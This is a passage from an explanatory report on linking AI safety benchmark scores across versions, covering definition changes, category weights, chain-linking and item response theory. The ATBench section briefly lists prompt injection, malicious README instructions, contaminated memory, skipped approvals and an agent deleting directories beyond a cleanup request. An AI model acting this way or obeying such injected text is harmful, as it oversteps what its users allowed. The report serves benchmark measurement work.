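Here the new definition mostly adds violations to the old ones. But the ratio would also be 1.25 if only 25 responses violated both definitions, 15 violated only the old one and 25 only the new one. The two definitions would then give different results for 40 responses instead of 14, and the old and new scores would measure quite different things. The State of Oregon's *Oregon Vital Statistics Report 1999* points out that even a ratio of 1.00 doesn't show that a category is unaffected. Equal numbers of cases may have moved in and out.

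More disagreement also makes the ratio less certain. With the numbers in the table, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.06 to 1.47, so the converted rate could be from 3.2% to 4.4%. With 40 disagreements, the interval is about 0.95 to 1.65, which includes 1, so the publisher can't be sure that the new definition is stricter.

### Why the ratio differs between models

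A ratio from one group of models may be wrong for another. Suppose the new definition also fails responses that don't encourage self-harm but overlook signs that the user is at risk. Chatbot A refuses most requests, while chatbot B answers at length and so has more opportunities to miss such signs. Each responds to 1,000 prompts:

| | Old violations | New violations | Own ratio | Rate predicted with the pooled ratio | Actual new rate |
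|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60 | 63 | 1.05 | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| Chatbot B | 20 | 37 | 1.85 | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The pooled ratio gives the correct average but the wrong result for each chatbot. It also predicts a gap of 5 percentage points between them, when the actual gap is 2.6. CDC, the US public health agency, similarly warns that its published ratios for death statistics may not suit particular age, race or sex groups, because causes of death differ between groups.

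Ratios can go out of date for the same reason. A publisher that calculates a ratio from the responses of 2024 models and applies it to 2026 models assumes that both generations give the same proportion of borderline answers. It also should not apply a ratio far outside the range of the original data. For example, a ratio of 1.25 would turn an old rate of 90% into 112.5%.

It is better to judge each model's old responses again under the new definition. This requires the saved responses but not access to the old model. MLCommons didn't publish the responses from v0.5 because some could have helped people cause harm, but a publisher can store them privately. AILuminate's software stores the outcome data from each run, so MLCommons should be able to judge the v1.0 responses again.

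Double coding works best if the same judge applies both definitions. If the publisher also retrains the judge for the new policy, the ratio reflects both the new definition and the retrained judge. Human raters could separate the two effects by applying both definitions to a sample of responses.

An entirely new category can't be converted this way, because it has no old count to divide by. A publisher can check old responses against the new policy, but the old prompts weren't designed to elicit the new harm. The new series has to start when the new prompts are introduced, unless the publisher can still run those prompts on old models.

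### Fixed branches and new leaves

The structure of some taxonomies could make later changes easier. AIR-Bench 2024 derives its risk categories from laws and company policies and arranges them in four tiers, with 314 categories in the finest tier. If a law changes, a publisher can look for the fine categories that came from it and leave the others unchanged. The publisher can also regroup fine categories without writing new prompts.

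The disadvantage is that each fine category gets few prompts. If AILuminate's 12,000 prompts were spread evenly over 314 categories, each would have about 38. At a true violation rate of 3%, the standard error for one category would be about 2.8 percentage points, almost as large as the rate. Categories this small are useful for building larger ones, but their scores are too noisy to show a trend.

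ATBench, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, keeps the top of its taxonomy fixed and changes the finest categories. The benchmark consists of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an AI agent did during a task. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes the taxonomy's three dimensions: where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. A flat list might put prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent) next to unauthorized access, although the first is a source of risk and the second is a result. ATBench can record each in its own dimension.

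The benchmark tests whether a model acting as judge can tell safe agent trajectories from unsafe ones, so higher scores are better. It doesn't measure how safe the agents are.

*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends ATBench to two settings. ATBench-Claw covers OpenClaw, an agent that works across tools, sessions and external services. It adds five risk sources, five failure modes and one type of harm. These additions include contaminated memory and actions that skip a required approval. ATBench-Codex covers OpenAI's coding agent and adds two risk sources, including malicious instructions in a README file, and two failure modes. It also gives many existing leaf categories a more specific meaning for coding.

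Yang and colleagues say the two sets remain comparable because they share a task, a three-part diagnosis and a method of generating data. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) claims only that results are comparable at the level of the three dimensions. Neither argument relies on trajectories common to both sets, but Yang and colleagues tested the same judges on both sets, and some of the results are below.

| Judge | Accuracy, Claw | Accuracy, Codex | Unsafe trajectories caught, Claw | Unsafe trajectories caught, Codex |
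|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 87.2% | 82.2% | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 83.8% | 76.6% | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 68.2% | 76.4% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 78.9% | 78.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.6% | 54.8% | 84.5% | 99.2% |

AgentDoG comes first on both sets, and Yang and colleagues call the ranking broadly stable. But Qwen3.5-4B moves from fifth among all 11 judges to second, ahead of a much larger model from the same family. Its accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, while Llama-3.3-70B's falls by 12. No single score conversion could fit both models, so the two sets would fail the test that Zhu and colleagues propose for a linked series.

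Part of the difference in accuracy arises because ATBench-Claw has more unsafe trajectories (296 of 500) than ATBench-Codex (250 of 500). A judge that labels every trajectory unsafe would score 59% on Claw and 50% on Codex. If Codex had the same proportion of unsafe trajectories as Claw, and AgentDoG's error rates on safe and unsafe trajectories stayed the same, its Codex accuracy would rise from 82.2% to about 84.0%, closing about a third of the gap between its two scores.

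The share of unsafe trajectories caught doesn't depend on this mix, and it varies even more. Llama-3.3-70B catches about half as large a share on Codex as on Claw, while Llama-3.1-8B catches a larger share on Codex. Tests with the same types of label can therefore differ in difficulty.

Old leaves also don't always keep their meaning. The wording of the original definitions stays the same, which is good practice, but annotators can choose only one main label in each dimension, so a new leaf can take cases from an old one. If an agent deletes important directories after a vague request to clean up temporary files, the original taxonomy could count this as an unconfirmed or over-privileged action. ATBench-Claw has a new leaf for this case, action scope overreach. The old leaf's results can change just because it no longer includes such cases.

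The claim in *AgentDoG 1.5* is reasonable if it means that researchers can ask the same three questions in each setting. For example, they could compare settings by whether judges have more trouble with risks from users or from tools. But a score of 80% on one set isn't equivalent to 80% on another.

Even the original ATBench needs a version label, because two papers use the same name for datasets of different sizes. *AgentDoG* reports 2,157 tools and 4,486 turns, while *AgentDoG 1.5* reports 2,084 tools and 1,000 trajectories of about nine turns each, or roughly 9,000 turns.

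### When a response belongs to another category

AILuminate assigns an unsafe response to the category of its prompt, even if the response contains a different hazard. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. A defamation prompt could lead to a response that defames nobody but helps with a nonviolent crime, and a response that endorses violence against a race fits both the hate and violent crimes categories. The defamation score is therefore the rate at which defamation prompts lead to any violation, which may differ from the rate at which the system defames people.

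Vidgen and colleagues tried to avoid overlap by writing each v0.5 prompt to fit only one category. They admit that some prompts, such as those with violent hate speech, still fit two. The rule also left out realistic cases. Much of the danger from chemical and biological weapons involves terrorism, but none of the weapons prompts did. For later versions, they considered allowing several category tags on each prompt.

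Ghosh and colleagues suggest that future versions could classify each response by the hazard it actually contains. This would make category scores more meaningful, but they would no longer be comparable with earlier scores. Suppose 1,000 defamation prompts produce 30 unsafe responses, of which 22 contain only defamation, five contain only help with nonviolent crime and three contain both. The current method counts all 30 towards defamation, for a score of 3.0%. Classifying by actual hazard would count 25 as defamation and eight as nonviolent crime, or 33 violations in 30 responses.

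The publisher would also have to choose a new denominator. Defamation could now appear in response to any of the 12,000 prompts, and dividing by 12,000 instead of 1,000 could make a category's rate look much lower.

The models that MLCommons considered as judges can name the type of violation, but its human raters only have to decide whether a response violates any policy. MLCommons therefore can't use their ratings to check whether a judge has chosen the right category. To check the new labels, it would need raters to label the hazards in at least a sample of responses. If it then stored both the prompt's category and the hazards in the response, it could continue the old series and start the new one from the same test run.

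## What a new category does to the overall score

Adding a category can change the overall score even when the results in every old category stay the same, because the score now averages in one more result. How much the score changes depends on how the publisher combines the categories.

### Three kinds of overall score

A **pooled rate** is the violation rate across all responses, as in AILuminate's overall score. An **equal-weight mean** is the average of the category rates, and a **worst-category score** is the highest category rate.

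Suppose a benchmark has four categories of 1,000 prompts each. The year-1 model has a violation rate of 1.0% in each category, and its successor, the year-2 model, has a rate of 0.5%. The publisher then adds a fifth category of 1,000 prompts, on which the year-2 model's rate is 10%.

| Overall score | Year-1 model, four categories | Year-2 model, four categories | Year-2 model, five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
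| Pooled rate | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Equal-weight mean | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Worst-category score | 1.0% | 0.5% | 10% |

The year-2 model gave 20 unsafe responses to the 4,000 old prompts and 100 to the 1,000 new ones, so its pooled rate is 120/5,000, or 2.4%. If the publisher tests each year's model only on the current version, the published rate rises from 1.0% to 2.4%, although the model improved in every old category.

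The pooled rate and the equal-weight mean agree here only because the categories are the same size. If the publisher had paid for just 250 new prompts, the year-2 model would have given about 25 unsafe responses to them, and the pooled rate would have been 1.06%, while the mean would still have been 2.4%. Under pooling, the budget for a category's prompts also determines how much that category counts toward the overall score.

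Pooling treats all unsafe responses as equally bad, so in AILuminate, health advice without a disclaimer counts as much as help with a chemical weapon. An equal-weight mean treats a percentage point as equally bad in every category. A worst-category score doesn't rise when other categories improve, which may suit a buyer who would reject a product over a single bad category. But it still compares rates across harms as if they were equally serious.

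The worst-category score is also sensitive to chance. If a model's true rate is 0.5% in every category, the worst of four categories with 1,000 prompts each will average about 0.7%, and the worst of 12 about 0.9%. Adding categories therefore makes models look slightly worse even if the new categories are no riskier than the old ones.

### Where the weights come from

Pooled rates and equal-weight means are both weighted averages. If $v_k$ is the violation rate in category $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, the overall score is:

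$$S = \sum_k w_k v_k$$

A consumer price index (CPI) has the same form, with price changes in place of violation rates. The International Monetary Fund's *Chapter 9. Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* describes how national statistical offices take their weights from surveys of household spending, and recommends updating them at least every five years. Safety benchmarks have no comparable survey of how much people suffer from each harm, so publishers have to choose the weights, even if they choose equal ones.

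When every category has equal weight, a subject's share of the overall score also depends on how the publisher divides the categories. AILuminate's specialized advice category makes up one twelfth (8%) of the score. If MLCommons split it into four categories of 1,000 prompts, one for each subject it covers, those four would make up four fifteenths (27%) of the score, even though the benchmark would cover no new harms.

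Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, propose correcting for this double counting by comparing benchmarks' written descriptions and giving less weight to those that resemble many others. A benchmark with a similarity of 0.5 to one otherwise isolated benchmark adds only a third as much weight as an unrelated one would. When they listed existing capability benchmarks again with the same scores, 354 model configurations moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking under equal weighting, but only 0.63 under the new weights.

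The method could help a publisher notice that a proposed category largely repeats an old one. But using it to set the weights of a safety benchmark would be risky, because two harms with similar descriptions can have different victims, and both may deserve full weight.

Other automatic weights have worse side effects. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) combines 452 public benchmarks to compare models for banking work. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three factors: how widely the ten best recent models differ on it, what share of recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are. Tests that every leading model passes therefore lose weight automatically. This makes sense for choosing between capable models, but in a safety benchmark it could remove the weapons category as soon as the ten best models had no failures in it. A model that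 then failed 5% of the weapons prompts would be outside the top ten, so the weight would stay at zero and its failures wouldn't count.

Hudson gives a benchmark no weight until at least three recent models have scores on it, and a low weight while few models do. A new category would therefore have little effect on the overall score when people were first finding out about the harm it covers.

### The composition effect

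If a new category gets weight $w$ and the old categories keep their relative weights, the new overall score is:

$$S_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,S_{\text{old}} + w\,c$$

Here $c$ is the model's violation rate in the new category. The score therefore changes by $w(c - S_{\text{old}})$, even though the model is the same. This change, called the composition effect, is 0.2 × (10 − 0.5), or 1.9 percentage points, for the year-2 model.

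A new category can also lower the overall score. If the year-2 model had never failed in the new category, its overall score would have dropped from 0.5% to 0.4%. A publisher could make every model look safer by adding categories that no model fails.

Whether the published score rises or falls can depend on the new category's weight. If the publisher gave the category a weight of 5% instead of 20%, the year-2 model would score 0.975%, slightly below the year-1 model's 1.0%. The score rises from year 1 to year 2 only if the weight is above about 5.3%.

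Price indices are usually less sensitive to the choice of weights, because prices tend to move together. In an example from the IMF, a food index rises to 101.36 with one set of weights and to 101.37 with another. In the safety example, the new category has 20 times the violation rate of the old ones, so its weight matters far more.

The publisher can check whether the year-2 model is less safe on the wider test by running the year-1 model on the new category. Suppose the year-1 model's violation rate there is 20%. It then has 240 unsafe responses in 5,000, a pooled rate of 4.8%, so the rate halved from year 1 to year 2 on the five-category test, as it did on the four old categories.

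The published rise of 1.4 points can be explained in two ways. In the first, the model's rate fell by 0.5 points on the old test, and the new category added 1.9 points to the later model's score. In the second, the new category added 3.8 points to the year-1 model's score, and the rate then fell by 2.4 points on the wider test. Both calculations are correct, so a publisher who says how much of a rise "comes from the new category" also has to say which model the figure refers to.

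If the rerun had shown the year-1 model failing only 5% of the new prompts, its pooled rate would have been 1.8%, and the increase to 2.4% would have been a real deterioration on the wider test. A rise after a category is added may therefore be real or an artefact of the addition. The scores on the four old categories can't show which, because they would have been the same in either case.

### How a new category reverses a ranking

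Suppose a rival of the year-2 model has a violation rate of 0.8% in each old category and 4% in the new one.

| Model | Four categories | New category | Five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2 model | 0.5% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Rival | 0.8% | 4% | 1.44% |

The year-2 model led by 0.3 points on the old test and trails by almost one point on the new one. With equal weights, adding a fifth category reverses the order if the model that was behind outscores the other in that category by more than four times the old gap (1.2 points here). For a thirteenth category in AILuminate, the difference would have to be more than 12 times the old gap. That can still be a small difference when systems are close. A lead of 0.1 points disappears if the other system scores 1.2 points higher in the new category.

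The two tests can both be right despite the reversal, because the year-2 model handles the old harms better and the new one worse. Which model is safer overall depends on how the categories are weighted. If the new category had a weight below about 4.8%, the year-2 model would stay ahead.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, examine how general this problem is. They borrow from social choice theory, the study of voting systems, by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. They measure a benchmark's diversity by how much model rankings differ across its tasks, from 0 if all tasks give the same ranking to 1 if the rankings are essentially random.

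For benchmarks that average scores, one study measured stability by replacing some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on a task but preserves their order. The researchers searched for the combination of noise levels across tasks that changed the overall ranking most. Shrinking a task's differences has the same effect on the overall ranking as lowering the task's weight, so the search also shows how much the ranking can change under different weights.

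The more the tasks differed in how they ranked models, the more the overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst mixture of noise reversed the order of 12% of its model pairs. For OpenLLM, which had a diversity of 0.82, the worst mixture reversed 54%.

These are worst cases, and the search could destroy almost all the information in some tasks. When Zhang and Hardt left at least half of each task's answers intact, the share of reversed pairs on OpenLLM fell to 13%. Most of the benchmarks they tested measure capability, so the results are weak evidence of how large the problem is in a safety benchmark. The trade-off should still apply. If a new risk category ranks models in the same way as the old ones, it leaves the ranking stable but adds little information about which model is safer. A category that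 reveals a different weakness is more useful, but it makes the overall ranking depend more on the category's weight.

Some benchmarks combine rankings instead of averaging scores, for example by counting how often each model beats the others. These have an additional problem, because adding a model can change the order of the models already there. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks in which two models are tied for first place. A new model loses to one of them on all nine tasks but beats the other on three, which breaks the tie even though the original models are still in the same order on every task. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, shows that no rule for combining rankings can avoid this in every case and also meet a few other reasonable conditions.

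In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a more recent analysis of HELM MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. They ranked models by their average position on accuracy, speed and length of answer. In 44 of the subjects, adding one model sometimes reversed the order of two others.

Gordienko and colleagues also found conditions under which the problem disappears. One is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. A majority vote between the metrics then gives a consistent ranking, and adding a model doesn't change the order of the others. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they checked, or about 41%.

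However, their solution only protects a ranking when models are added. Adding a risk category is like adding a voter, which can change the majority however orderly the votes are. A safety benchmark that averages violation rates already prevents new models from reordering existing ones, because a system's rate doesn't depend on which other systems the publisher tests. A grade relative to a reference system can still depend on that choice.

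### Core sets, category profiles and reruns

The publisher in the example now tests a year-3 model on all five categories and gets a pooled rate of 1.8%. That is an improvement on the year-2 model's 2.4%, but the overall score doesn't show where the improvement happened. These three candidates for the year-3 model all have 90 unsafe responses in 5,000:

| Year-3 model | Four old categories | New category | Pooled rate |
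|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.25% | 8% | 1.8% |
| Candidate B | 0.5% | 7% | 1.8% |
| Candidate C | 1.0% | 5% | 1.8% |

A **core-set series** continues the score for the four old categories alone. It separates the candidates immediately because they can be compared with the year-2 model, which scored 0.5% on those categories. Candidate A has halved that rate, candidate B has matched it, and candidate C is back at the year-1 level. However, the core set doesn't measure the new harm, and if its score remains the headline number, developers have little reason to work on harms outside the old categories.

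A **category profile** gives all five rates separately and leaves the weighting to the reader. But a long profile produces false alarms. If a publisher compares two equally safe models in 12 categories and uses the usual 5% significance level for each, there is a 46% chance that at least one category will show a significant difference. The publisher can use a stricter level for each category, but will then miss more real differences.

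Rerunning old models gives the clearest trend on the wider test (4.8%, 2.4% and 1.8%). If the judge and the old categories haven't changed, each old model only has to answer the 1,000 new prompts, because its earlier results are still valid. If the year-1 model is no longer available, the wider series can only begin with year 2.

### Chain-linking

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they change the basket of goods in a consumer price index. They can't collect last year's prices for products they weren't tracking, so they link the two series by calculating the old and new indexes for the same period and using their ratio to put later results on the old scale. In an example from the IMF, a food index with the old basket stands at 119.88 in December 2017, and the new basket starts at 100 in the same month. The linking factor is about 1.199, so a later value of 102 on the new basket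 becomes 122.3 on the old scale.

In the safety example, the year-2 model can serve as the link, because it has scores on both versions. The year-3 model's chained score is:

$$0.5\% \times \frac{1.8}{2.4} = 0.375\%$$

The published series would then be 1.0%, 0.5% and 0.375%, with no jump. This assumes that the year-3 model improved on the old four categories by the same proportion as on all five. None of the three candidates did. Their rates on the old categories are 0.25%, 0.5% and 1.0%, yet all three have a chained score of 0.375%, a rate that none of them had on any of these sets of prompts.

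The result also depends on which model provides the link. The year-1 model would give the same answer, but only because its successor halved the rate on both versions of the benchmark. Linking through the rival would make the factor 0.8/1.44 and the year-3 model's chained score 1.0% instead of 0.375%. The IMF prefers an overlap of a whole year to a single month, because one month can be unusual. A benchmark publisher could similarly average over several models, although the pooled ratio can still be wrong for each of them.

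Chance adds more uncertainty because the year-2 model gave only 20 unsafe responses on the old test. If unsafe responses occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the chained score runs from roughly 0.24% to 0.59%, even if the assumption about equal proportions is true.

If a statistical office wants to calculate a price index for earlier years with a new basket, it also needs past prices for the new products. In another IMF example, brisket's past prices are assumed to have followed the trend for stew beef, and corned beef's the trend for meat in general. A benchmark publisher who couldn't rerun the year-1 model might similarly assume that the rate for the new harm had halved between years 1 and 2, as the rates for the old harms did. In the main example, that would give the correct 20% for the year-1 model. But if that model's real rate was 5%, the publisher would report that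 the rate had halved when it had doubled.

The biggest difference between price indices and safety scores is that people use a price index to measure change, and its level is arbitrary. For example, the European Central Bank aims for inflation of 2% over the medium term, according to Eurostat's *Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices (HICP) Methodological Manual* (2024). Adding an expensive product to the basket doesn't mean prices have risen, so a statistical office is right to remove the resulting jump in the index.

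The level of a violation rate matters. The rate jumped from 0.5% to 2.4% because the publisher discovered that the year-2 model often fails in a way the old test didn't measure. Chain-linking removes that jump from the series, so a buyer who sees 0.375% would not guess that the year-3 model gives unsafe responses to 1.8% of all prompts and, depending on the candidate, to 5% to 8% of those in the new category.

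Even for prices, the IMF wants statistical offices to tell users that a linked series is "not strictly comparable" with the old one. A benchmark publisher who needs a single continuous line could present it as an index, with year 1 at 100, year 2 at 50 and year 3 at 37.5, so that readers don't mistake it for a violation rate. The publisher should show the actual rates for the old categories and the new one beside the index.

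## Linking versions through shared prompts and shared models

Chain-linking uses only a single model's overall score on each version. A more careful link uses the individual verdicts behind that score, or the scores of many models. This requires the two versions to share prompts (anchor items), or testers to have run some of the same models on both (anchor models).

### A system's level and a prompt's difficulty

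Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing. They estimate how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are from the same table of answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the method to safety benchmarks by counting a safe response as a correct answer. In the two-parameter model, the chance that a system responds safely to a prompt is:

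$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The latent level $\theta$ describes how safely the system tends to respond in general. A higher $\theta$ here means a safer system, the reverse of Costa's equation. The difficulty $b$ is the level at which a system has an even chance of responding safely. The discrimination $a$ controls how quickly that chance rises with the level, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

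A system one unit above a prompt's difficulty responds safely 73% of the time if $a$ is 1, and 88% of the time if $a$ is 2. If $a$ is close to zero, the verdict on that prompt is weak evidence of the system's level. The prompt may be ambiguous, for instance, or the judge may often misclassify the responses.

An analyst who knows how difficult each prompt is can compare systems that answered different prompts. A system that fails 5% of a hard set may have a higher safety level than one that fails 2% of an easy set. This makes IRT attractive for a benchmark whose prompts keep changing.

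But a chatbot's level depends on which prompts it fails as well as how many. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. Suppose two chatbots each fail one prompt out of the same 100. The chatbot that failed the prompt with lower discrimination gets the higher level. That can be a poor guide to safety, because low discrimination only means that chatbots that fail the prompt aren't especially likely to fail others. If some chatbots are careful about everything except nerve agents, the nerve-agent prompts will have low discrimination, and failing them will lower a chatbot's level only slightly.

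### Why separate fits give different scales

The formula depends only on the difference between $\theta$ and $b$. If an analyst adds 0.5 to every level and every difficulty, all the predicted probabilities stay the same, so the data don't determine the zero point. The analyst has to choose it, for example by setting the average system's level to zero.

Suppose a publisher fits the old version to last year's systems and the new version to this year's, and sets the average to zero both times. If this year's systems are safer, zero now stands for a higher level, and a prompt that hasn't changed will look easier than before. Three anchor items might come out like this:

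| Anchor item | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three anchors have moved by the same amount, so the analyst adds 0.5 to every level and difficulty on the new scale. A new chatbot's level of 0.8 becomes 1.3. Without the link, the chatbot would have looked less safe than last year's chatbot at 1.0, although it is safer.

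The linked level also predicts a violation rate on the old prompts. For a set of $n$ prompts, the expected rate is:

$$V(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(a_i(\theta - b_i)\big)\Big]$$

If the three anchors each have a discrimination of 1, a chatbot at 1.3 has an expected violation rate of 24% on them. An analyst who forgot the shift and used 0.8 would get 33%. The same sum over all the old prompts gives a chatbot's expected score on the whole old version, even if the chatbot never took it. This works only if responses to the old and new prompts depend on the same level, which is doubtful when the new prompts cover a new kind of harm.

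The unit of the scale is as arbitrary as its zero. Doubling every level and difficulty and halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. The general link therefore has a stretch $A$ as well as a shift $B$:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} = A\,\theta_{\text{new}} + B, \qquad b_{\text{old}} = A\,b_{\text{new}} + B, \qquad a_{\text{old}} = \frac{a_{\text{new}}}{A}$$

If the anchors had been at −1, −0.5 and 0 on the new scale, they would be half as far apart as before. The stretch would be 2, the shift would be 1, and the chatbot's score of 0.8 would become 2.6.

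Real anchors never agree this closely. If anchor C had moved by 1.1 instead of 0.5, the average shift would be 0.7 and the median would still be 0.5. The estimate for anchor C could be noisy, or the prompt could have become easier, perhaps because developers trained on it. More anchors reduce the noise in the estimated shift. If every difficulty has a standard error of 0.3 in each fit, a shift estimated from three anchors has a standard error of about 0.24, nearly half the size of the shift. With 100 anchors, the standard error is about 0.04.

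*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a more elaborate version of this link. The method fits each period separately, drops any anchor whose estimates haven't settled in either fit, then chooses the stretch and shift that bring the remaining anchors' response curves as close together as possible. It repeats the link for many plausible sets of estimates so that the link's uncertainty carries over into the final results. The paper argues that this requires only that the anchors stay stable as a group, whereas carrying old item estimates forward assumes that each item has stayed the same.

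### Freezing the anchors

An analyst could avoid linking by refitting all the data together whenever the benchmark grows, a method psychometricians call concurrent calibration. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks. Refitting takes more resources as the number of models and the size of the benchmark increase, and each refit moves the scale, so levels published earlier can no longer be compared with new ones.

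Their alternative is fixed parameter calibration, a standard method in human testing that they say nobody had applied to language models. It works in four steps:

1. A group of reference models answers the base datasets, and the analyst fits an IRT model to the responses.
2. The analyst sorts the items into clusters with similar estimated properties and picks the most representative item in each cluster as an anchor. The anchors' parameters never change again.
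3. When a new dataset arrives, the analyst estimates its parameters while keeping those of the anchors fixed, so the new items come out on the old scale. The new dataset then supplies anchors of its own.
4. A new model answers only the anchors collected so far. Its estimated level predicts its accuracy on the full datasets.

Habba and colleagues use a version of IRT in which each model has several levels and each item has a separate discrimination for each level. The number of levels needed for safety data has to be determined separately.

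The researchers tested the method on two collections of existing results. One had 395 models and six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The other had 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU. The researchers added the datasets one at a time in random order and predicted each model's accuracy on the newest one. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error didn't grow as they added datasets. The predicted ranking of the models had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the ranking from the full datasets.

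Judging whether IRT explains this result requires a comparison with the baseline. Habba and colleagues used random sampling as the baseline, which just averages a model's accuracy on randomly chosen items from the new dataset. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Method | Leaderboard, 25 items | Leaderboard, 100 items | Leaderboard, 200 items | MMLU, 10 items | MMLU, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
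| Random sampling | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Concurrent calibration | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Fixed parameter calibration | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

Freezing the anchors keeps the scale stable and performs almost as well as refitting everything. But most of the advantage over a simple average disappears by 100 items. Many MMLU subjects have only 100 to 300 questions, so 100 items may be most of a subject's questions.

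All the datasets test knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness rather than responses to harmful requests, so the method's accuracy on violation rates is unknown. An error of 2 or 3 points is small compared with an accuracy of 70%, but larger than a violation rate of 1%. Low rates are also hard to estimate from few prompts. A system with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of giving no unsafe response to 100 typical prompts, and a system with a rate of 2% has a 13% chance.

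Harder anchors would help. In the two-parameter model, the information that one verdict gives about a system's level is:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

Here $P$ is the chance of a safe response. A prompt the system handles safely half the time gives about 25 times as much information as one it handles safely 99% of the time.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds its anchor sets on this principle. It makes a reusable set for each category, keeping only items that at least one reference model passes 20% to 80% of the time. This saves money while new models stay within the range of the reference models. If a model falls outside that range, the set may contain too few items near the point where the model starts to fail, which makes the estimate of its level imprecise. The method then generates new items near that point and links them to the existing scale. A safety benchmark would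 often need such new items, because developers are trying to make models safer than all earlier ones.

Anchors still need variety. When Habba and colleagues chose the items with the highest discrimination instead of a representative selection, the errors became much larger because those items were too similar to one another. Frozen anchors also preserve any mistakes in the first calibration, so the results depend heavily on the initial group of models. On the leaderboard data, the method was unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at roughly 100, while on MMLU 25 were enough.

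### Linking through shared models

If a publisher replaces all the prompts, as MLCommons did between v0.5 and v1.0, there are no anchor items. The versions can still be linked if some models have scores on both. Suppose three models have these violation rates:

| Shared model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Model 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Model 3 | 4% | 7.7% |

On the log-odds scale, where a rate $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, each model's value rises by about 0.7. A later model with a rate of 3% on the new version would therefore score about 1.5% on the old one.

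At rates this low, a constant shift in log-odds is almost the same as a constant ratio, so chain-linking is roughly this method with a single shared model. With three models, the publisher can begin to check whether the ratio is the same for all of them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extend the idea from two versions to many benchmarks. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and the rest at Google DeepMind. Their formula looks like IRT, but it uses a model's overall score on a benchmark where IRT would use its response to each item:

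$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark, as long as other models connect their benchmarks. For example, an early model may have results only on easy tests and a recent one only on hard tests, but models from the years between can have results on both.

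The data contained 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the tests. Any IRT scale needs a fixed zero and unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%.

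On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single scale explains 81% of the variation on average, but some models depart from it consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models do worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code. If a developer concentrated on preventing one kind of harm, its models would presumably depart from a safety scale in a similar way.

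For a safety benchmark, the method's main advantage is that it needs no item-level results, so MLCommons could use it without revealing anything about its hidden prompts. Its drawback is that it doesn't account for how a benchmark's score is made up. If someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit in effect gives it double weight. An equal-weight mean of categories has the same problem.

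The method also works poorly on benchmarks where most scores are near one end of the scale. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest tests are too high, since few models do well on them yet and the curve is nearly flat near zero. Safety scores tend to cluster at the other end, where most responses are safe and the curve is just as flat, so small differences in violation rates would become large and uncertain differences in level.

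### METR's change of version

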